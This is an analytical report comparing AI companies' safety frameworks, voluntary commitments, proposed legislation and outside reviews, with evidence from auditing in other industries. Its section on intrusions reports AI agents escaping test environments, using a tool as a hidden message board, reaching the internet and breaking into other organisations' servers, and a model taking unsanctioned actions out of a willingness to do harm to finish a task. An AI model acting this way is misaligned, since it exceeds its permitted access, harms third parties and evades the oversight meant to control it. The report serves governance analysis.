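Most of the frameworks share a structure, but a shared framework would also need thresholds that classify the same model the same way. The thresholds for biological weapons are the best ones to compare, because almost every company covers these weapons. Anthropic's wording below dates from July 2026 and OpenAI's from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. Google DeepMind's and Meta's wording appears as METR quoted it in December 2025, and both companies have updated their texts since.

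In a hypothetical test of a model called Egret, a developer asks 150 volunteers with science degrees to each write a workable plan for producing a known dangerous pathogen. Fifty use only tools that were available in 2021, and five of them succeed (10%). Another 50 use a competitor's model that anyone can download, and 20 succeed (40%). The last 50 use Egret, and 20 succeed. In this example, everyone accepts the plans as good evidence of what the volunteers could really do.

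| Company | What the model must do to cross the threshold | Compared with what | Does Egret cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | Yes |
| Anthropic (non-novel weapons) | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | The threshold doesn't say | Probably |
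| Google DeepMind (uplift level 1) | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | Depends on estimates of attacks and deaths |
| Meta ("critical") | "Uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to a catastrophe | Whatever else could enable it | No |

Egret quadruples the success rate compared with 2021, so under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) the developer would need strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it. Meta's rule to stop development would not apply, because the downloadable model is just as useful and so Egret doesn't uniquely enable anything under Meta's wording. Meta's lower thresholds depend on how much uplift a model provides, which would be zero if Meta measured it against the downloadable model.

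There is a case for a baseline that moves with the market, since withholding one more model may protect few people if a dangerous ability is already free to download. But that baseline gets looser after every careless release, while OpenAI's stays fixed at 2021 whatever competitors do. A shared framework would have to choose one, and the choice would matter more to a company that publishes weights than to one that sells access through its own servers.

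The companies also plan different responses to more dangerous models. If a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's most similar threshold is a model that can stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists in developing a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. For such a model, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and give policymakers recommendations on early detection. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but doesn't promise to adopt them alone.

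Companies differ on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI's framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Stelling and colleagues quote xAI's threshold as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore be above xAI's threshold but below OpenAI's, although OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

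A company may use more than one definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, states that the Preparedness Framework may define the term differently. Anthropic uses the plain meaning of the term in its own policy and addresses statutory definitions elsewhere.

The texts also keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel biological weapons, and in July it revised the one for automated research, which it admitted had been hard to define. This supports the claim that companies can revise rules quickly. But if several companies had to approve each change, they would probably revise less often or agree on looser wording that needed less revision.

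### If a competitor releases without safeguards

All four companies have left themselves room to loosen their requirements if a competitor is less careful. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it said it might "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Its conditions include announcing the adjustment and remaining more protective than the competitor. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues did not find this provision in the previous version. Meta doesn't need a separate clause, because a competitor's release can mean its own model is no longer unique.

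Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. It makes two promises to delay, both about models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to try to match any better safeguard a competitor has if doing so would be no more burdensome than it was for the competitor, though this doesn't necessarily involve delay.

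Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are level, and one competitor releases such a model without safeguards. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because it is not ahead and not all of its competitors are careful. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but nobody could show that it had failed to consider it.

Anthropic argues in its defence that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one paused while others went on, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company always had the right to revise its policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if others didn't make similar commitments. On this view, the new text differs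 only in being more candid.

The argument is sound for a single company, and it matches the theory, in which a developer does worst when it is the only one to keep an agreement. It becomes a problem when every company adopts it. Stelling and colleagues point out that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline the others measure themselves against also falls. One careless release could therefore loosen the rules at four companies without any of them breaking a promise.

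Each company also judges for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are equivalent, usually without seeing them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which of its scenarios applies. A joint body with access to every company could supply that information, which is perhaps the best argument for creating one. It could make Anthropic's second promise a real constraint, but only if every company with a comparable model took part, since one company staying out is enough to release Anthropic from the promise.

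### The laws that companies propose

Several companies have concluded that voluntary texts can't solve this problem, and have asked for legislation and suggested what it should contain. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico, Anthropic showed American lawmakers a draft bill in October 2026. The bill would let the government seek to block a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

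Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model's release or use. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. No other federal department could suspend a model under the scheme. The bill would also override some state rules on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation.

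Critics called the proposal autocratic and accused technology companies of dictating acceptable body counts. That charge seems unfair as an objection to the number itself, because any harm threshold implies some figure, OpenAI's own framework uses a far higher one, and California's legislature had already written thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion into law.

The criticism of who writes the rules is stronger for the rest of the bill. A developer gains if only one department can act against it, if that department must first persuade a judge, and if state rules no longer apply. The word "imminent" may matter more than the number, because a capability threshold doesn't require anybody to be planning an attack. OpenAI's framework would require safeguards for Egret, but a government lawyer might struggle to show that 20 successful volunteers out of 50 amounted to an imminent risk of mass death.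 An order issued once somebody was using Egret to build a weapon could come too late, and a judge could not recall the weights if the developer had published them.

A defender could reply that a court can enforce this test. Judges regularly decide whether a threatened harm is serious and close enough to justify an order, and they hear both sides before a final ruling. They could hold a company that disobeyed in contempt. The chief executive could not reinterpret the threshold after a bad result or amend it the night before a release, as Heron's developer could. A company's draft is also only a proposal until Congress passes it, so lawmakers could delete "imminent" or let other departments act.

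A test that a company drafts and courts enforce is probably better than a stricter one that the company enforces against itself, as long as the test can be met before the harm occurs. Whether it can depends on the evaluators as well as the wording. Anthropic has suggested assigning evaluators at random, which would give them less reason to please the companies that pay them.

A month earlier, on 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to legislate before it adjourned, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company asked for common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity requirements and clear rules on reporting incidents. It also wanted the law to require monitoring for misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend),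 prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and an alignment evaluation before a model is deployed.

OpenAI also backed four Californian bills, two of which the governor had signed the day before. It calls this "reverse federalism", in which states build up a standard that Congress later adopts. Stanciuc commented that a company asking for regulation is "usually asking to be regulated in a particular way". The theory suggests checking whether the company would have to change anything. A duty to give written notice when a model escapes its controls would burden any developer whose models do so, and OpenAI would have less freedom to decide what the public learns. The requirement for an alignment evaluation is harder to judge, because much depends on who sets the pass mark and whether a model that fails can still be sold.

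*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), published in the magazine Tech Policy Press, compared the policy statements of five companies. It found that their most consequential disagreement was over whether to slow or stop frontier development.

| Company | Who could stop a release | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency with power to block dangerous models | Independent assessors, with random assignment |
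| Microsoft (2023 proposal) | A regulator that licenses models | Testing as part of licensing |
| OpenAI | Not addressed; an existing federal centre would become the main testing body | Independent audits required by state law |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
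| Meta | Nobody before release; the government would see partly trained models instead | Not mentioned |

Anthropic's policy statements call for an agency that can block a release, but under its draft bill the Commerce Department would have to go to court. Google's proposed audits would check whether a company had followed its own rules, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead.

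Some companies that would have to follow these rules had no part in drafting them. Pielemeier and colleagues note that competitors have objected to the leading companies' proposals, and link to an essay by Cohere on who gets to define the rules for AI. Cohere has an interest as well, because it scored lowest in the SaferAI study. Pielemeier and colleagues want governance that is more inclusive, is grounded in human rights, and clearly assigns liability.

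The three companies planning a joint standards body also disagree with one another. In their proposals to government, Anthropic wants an authority that can block a release, Google prefers self-certification, and OpenAI leaves the question open.

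## Records of conduct: whether companies kept their promises

The frameworks show only what companies are willing to write down. The longest record of whether companies keep their promises comes from the voluntary commitments they began making at the White House in July 2023.

### The promises of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that follow the original wording, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised. Leaks and press reports didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed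 on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Five of the six companies in the September accord had also signed in 2023, and Nvidia scored lowest of those five, with 50%.

Companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, with an average score of 92%. That average is inflated because half of the companies made no such models and mostly earned their points by default. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of them followed an existing industry standard, and six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the body behind it. Competing companies can evidently keep a shared technical rule, at least when they helped write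 it and it doesn't stop them from selling their products.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%. Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, which can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none earned more than two of the three points. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme against insider threats.

A company could have received these zeros without breaking its promises, because only the commitment on public reporting, which accounts for seven of the 30 questions, required companies to publish anything. If Heron's developer screened its staff carefully but didn't disclose it, it would get the same zero as a company that let any employee copy the weights. It may even have good security reasons for keeping its measures secret. The study is therefore fairly strong evidence that outsiders couldn't tell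 how well companies protected their weights, but only weak evidence that companies neglected to protect them.

Some of the other low scores are harder to excuse as good practices that companies didn't disclose. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero, but a reward program has to be public to attract reports. OpenAI also lost points for not adequately describing its main model's limitations and appropriate uses, both of which it had promised to publish.

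The method can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other behaviour contradicted them, because the commitment was too vague for a stricter test.

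A high score is also not evidence that a promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they had good commercial reasons to do that anyway. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed that September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The White House did not set up a procedure for monitoring what companies did, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the promises from what the companies would have done without them.

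### When a promise becomes expensive

A score from a single date also doesn't account for promises that a company rewrites before they constrain it much. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened important parts of their frameworks.

OpenAI's December 2023 framework allowed the company to release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version added a clause that lets OpenAI loosen its requirements after a competitor's careless release. OpenAI presented this as a response to changes at the frontier. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and check that an adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but it would make both judgements itself.

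The revision also dropped persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, and OpenAI planned to deal with it through other policies. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this made it voluntary, rather than mandatory, to test whether a model could spread disinformation. According to *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety*, a former employee complained that OpenAI had also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given extra training) and had left this off its published list of changes. If so, the omission may be worse than the change, because outsiders can't object to a weaker rule they haven't noticed.

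OpenAI tightened its rules in one respect by promising to publish a report on its safeguards with each new model, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

Anthropic gave up a more demanding promise. Its original policy, which PC Gamer quotes, implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this requirement with safety roadmaps, regular risk reports and much narrower promises to delay. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that commitments by one company alone no longer made sense given the competition, according to *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

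The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin later listed the policy rewrite among Anthropic's retreats. He added that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework alongside its main one, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility, according to a summary of his reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei also listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strict filters on biology and support for California's law on frontier AI.

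In general, companies have good reason to revise their early rules. Both companies wrote their first frameworks in 2023, when almost nobody had experience testing for dangerous capabilities, and they should replace a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing. This justifies changes such as Anthropic's July revision of its threshold for automated research.

It does less to justify dropping the promise to pause. A company loses more by pausing when it has competitors, but that doesn't make a model with inadequate safeguards any safer. Anthropic could reply that it had since learned that other developers and governments wouldn't follow its example, which strengthens its case against pausing alone. But a promise to pause only matters when the company has something to lose by pausing. Anthropic could have predicted in 2023 that some competitors might not stop, and people who relied on its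 promise were counting on it to hold in that situation.

A framework could let the company improve its tests at any time but restrict changes that weaken its response to a bad result. Those changes would apply only to models the company hadn't yet started training, or would need an outsider's consent. Under such a rule, Heron's developer could not have raised its threshold from double to triple after the testers reported a bad result.

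### What outside reviewers saw

In its risk reports, Anthropic explains how much danger it thinks its models pose and why. METR reviewed parts of two of these reports in 2026.

In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey with a small sample, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone, but its own tests and several months of experience with Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model couldn't automate research. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report in response.

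In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. Limited capability can be expected to offer less protection with each new model. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

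METR based that review, published on 20 October, entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

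METR had much closer access to Anthropic for its next assessment, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. That is roughly 140 days of work, compared with the thirty that American officials needed for an innovative mine-safety plan.

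On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis. METR still didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information.

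Anthropic used that right heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason, and possibly a safety reason too. But because of the redactions, the public has to take METR's word for the conclusions instead of Anthropic's, and can't check either.

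METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic's public report in August was milder than the private version. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. The private version also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two, although Anthropic thought its estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97,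 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence may well have been true. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, its own contribution is a factor of about 1.8, and METR's estimate covers a slightly later period. But readers could not have known how close the company was to a factor of two, or how unsure it was. The company had a stake in the answer, and it chose defensible wording that left out the most worrying part of its own assessment.

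The wording mattered because Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that the review may have had some influence, though Anthropic could have been about to make the declaration anyway.

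Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, too weak and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to step aside. METR's criticisms of Anthropic this autumn are some evidence that these ties don't soften its findings, but they don't address the argument that METR is too weak. METR can publicly disagree with Anthropic, but it can't stop it from releasing a model, and Anthropic can end METR's access.

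Much less is known about the other developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But Anthropic has let METR examine it for longer and in more depth, so its mistakes are over-represented in the public record. A company that published no risk report also could not have been caught understating anything in one.

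### Intrusions during tests

Companies often test a model's hacking ability with its usual safeguards switched off to see what it can do at its most capable. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from such a test and broke into parts of OpenAI's own network and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

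OpenAI had missed several warnings. About two months earlier, an internal team had seen an agent use a software tool as an improvised message board, and agents reach the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the message board. The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI later admitted that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

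The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, but the people responding to it were free to decide that the result wasn't serious enough, much like the chief executive looking at Heron's 1.75. That mistake would have been less likely under a rule that any unauthorised contact with the internet suspends a test until a senior person from outside the project agrees to restart it, though such a rule would also cause some false alarms.

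OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, but it wasn't applying them to this test. Anthropic had a similar gap. It introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but they did not cover contractors' conversations with its models until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and perhaps easier to supervise, but anyone who knew only that Anthropic had adopted the filters would have assumed that they covered contractors too.

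Both gaps are where the theory would suggest looking, in a company's own use of its models, which customers never see.

On 30 July, after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests built by an outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic found the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts.

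The scan missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The January intrusion had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and it came to light because an outsider was going to look at the records.

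On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how, in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Because the institute had run the tests, it could disclose the incident itself rather than leave that decision to the developer.

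Anthropic's explanations also changed. In a letter to Congress, it described incidents of this kind as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Mowshowitz notes that the company walked back the letter, which was on Calvin's list, and that Amodei agreed it could have handled the matter better. The letter is a small example of a conflict of interest. Anthropic had disclosed the facts fairly quickly, but its account to the people who might regulate it favoured the explanation that reflected least badly on its models.

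Still, companies disclosed much of this evidence themselves. Anthropic notified the organisations affected by its four incidents and made the contractor chats public in its own risk report. OpenAI published a technical report that included its staff's decision to let the test continue. But state attorneys general were asking OpenAI to preserve documents at the time, and news that Alabama had opened an investigation had come out two days earlier, so the company may have felt some pressure to disclose.

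### A delayed training run

Anthropic's decisions announced on 30 November 2026 are the strongest recent evidence that a developer will accept a real setback for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Over the summer, OpenAI had paused some work and delayed its Astra model after the Hugging Face breach.

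Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a company with a loose rule can still choose to be careful, which sceptics of self-regulation have reason to take seriously. Six weeks is a long time in a market where Zuckerberg called even a month's delay dangerous, and the delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

But the effect on the pace of AI may be tiny. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is probably partly because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so it can find better methods during the delay and use them when training starts.

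The length of the delay may also be the wrong measure. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights harder to steal and its tests harder to escape, the next model could be safer even if its release is barely delayed. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic announces a new model unusually early in 2027, but to judge whether its security was good enough when training resumed, they would need the kind of access METR had and permission to publish their findings.

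## Experiments and statistical studies from other industries

Access and permission to publish don't help much if an inspector has a reason to please the company it inspects. METR took no money from Anthropic, but most auditors depend on their clients' fees. There are too few AI developers to measure how much this dependence matters, so the best measurements come from industries where researchers could compare hundreds of plants or thousands of loans.

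### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollution in the plant's air and wastewater. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for a false report. Despite these rules, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the required samples. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples would have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant.

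*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different arrangement at 473 plants around two large cities. The researchers put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the first group. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

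Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules without warning the auditors. Auditors at these plants had reported 7% of readings for airborne particles as over the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention.

Across all pollutants, 56% of the back-checks at these plants were within the limit, but auditors reported a share almost 29 percentage points higher. The new rules removed 23 of those points, or about 80% of the false reports. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant wasn't paying them. Better auditors volunteering for the new scheme therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

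Plants also polluted less once their auditors became more truthful. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% where a reading was over ten times the limit. Plants therefore changed their behavior in response to honest reports mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

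The pollution estimate is less certain than the honesty estimate because it depends heavily on a few plants with extreme readings. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts it roughly in half, to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since the same plants had bad records before. The trial also introduced its changes together, so it can't show whether random assignment would work without back-checks, or back-checks without central payment. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. Two years may also be too short for plants to find ways of corrupting the back-checkers.

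### Banks that measured their own risk

Frontier developers mostly produce their own risk figures, and so do large banks. A bank has to fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the loss if borrowers don't repay. Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate the risk of loans to companies. The fewer defaults a model predicted, the less capital the bank needed.

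This was only partly self-regulation. German supervisors had to approve each model, and did so only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years. Banks also had to revalidate their models every year. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied 1,603 German banks. Only 45 took up the option, but they were the largest and made about half of the loans.

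These 45 banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, as supervisors approved the models. They also reported predictions for loans still under the standard rules, where the predictions had no effect on capital. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare both sets of predictions from the same banks with what happened over the following year. They had about 297,000 yearly records from 2008 to 2012, all for loans of at least €1.5 million.

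| | Prediction determined capital | Prediction did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rate of default within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual rate of default | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Predictions were too low where a low figure saved the bank money and slightly too high where it didn't. The recession can't explain the difference, because it affected both groups and the gap appeared in every year.

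The two groups of borrowers might still have differed in some way that the models missed, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from two banks, only one of which had already moved its loan to the new system. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. The bank whose capital depended on the estimate gave a figure 22% to 29% lower. If the other bank estimated 1%, for example, this bank would typically estimate between 0.71% and 0.78%.

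Banks with less spare capital also gave lower estimates for the same company in the same year than well-funded banks did. The errors were largest for the loans that banks rated safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks expected 0.06% to default and 0.53% did, about nine times as many. Sorting loans by their estimates would produce some of this pattern even if every bank were honest, because the lowest estimates include the most optimistic mistakes. But honest mistakes should also make the highest estimates too high, and actual defaults exceeded those as well. The banks' incentives fit the pattern better, because the capital formula let them gain most by lowering estimates that were already low.

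Behn and colleagues calculated that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion, or 76%, more capital against the unsecured part of these loans if the formula had used actual default rates.

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and the banks didn't cut their predictions for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new system. Most of the problem lay in new loans, which could have an innocent explanation. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one whose model happens to be too optimistic may offer the best terms and win the business, so it ends up with the loans it has misjudged. The researchers can't rule this out, but a bank that believed its own model should have charged less for those loans, and the banks charged more, which suggests they knew about the risk. The interest rate data are weaker, however, because the researchers had to infer the rates from repayments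 and company accounts, and could do so for only about 12,000 of the records.

The supervisors didn't notice because they had hundreds of models to check and judged them one at a time, which left few defaults to learn from in each case. They also didn't see the interest rates. The next version of the international rules limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital below the standard requirement. An AI regulator could similarly set minimum safeguards for any model above a certain level of general ability, whatever the developer's own tests suggested about its dangers.

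### A code without penalties

The German banks had a supervisor, but some voluntary codes have neither a supervisor nor penalties. The most closely studied of these is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association began in 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but the code did not say how far emissions had to fall. Companies assessed their own progress. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

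Comparing members with non-members could mislead because companies chose whether to join. The code would look effective if companies already planning to cut emissions joined to get credit for the cuts, and harmful if companies with bad records joined to deflect criticism. Heavy polluters may also find it easier to improve because they haven't yet made the cheapest cuts.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. They used a federal register of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, with data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of the same size in the same line of business. Members were larger and better known than other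 companies. They also polluted more than similar companies and worked in more polluting parts of the industry.

After allowing for size, line of business and starting emissions, King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members. They then compared each company with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between the companies that joined and those that didn't. Membership was still associated with slower improvement, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This second test is cautious because it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Together, the results are fairly good evidence that the code didn't speed up members' improvement, and weak evidence that it slowed it down.

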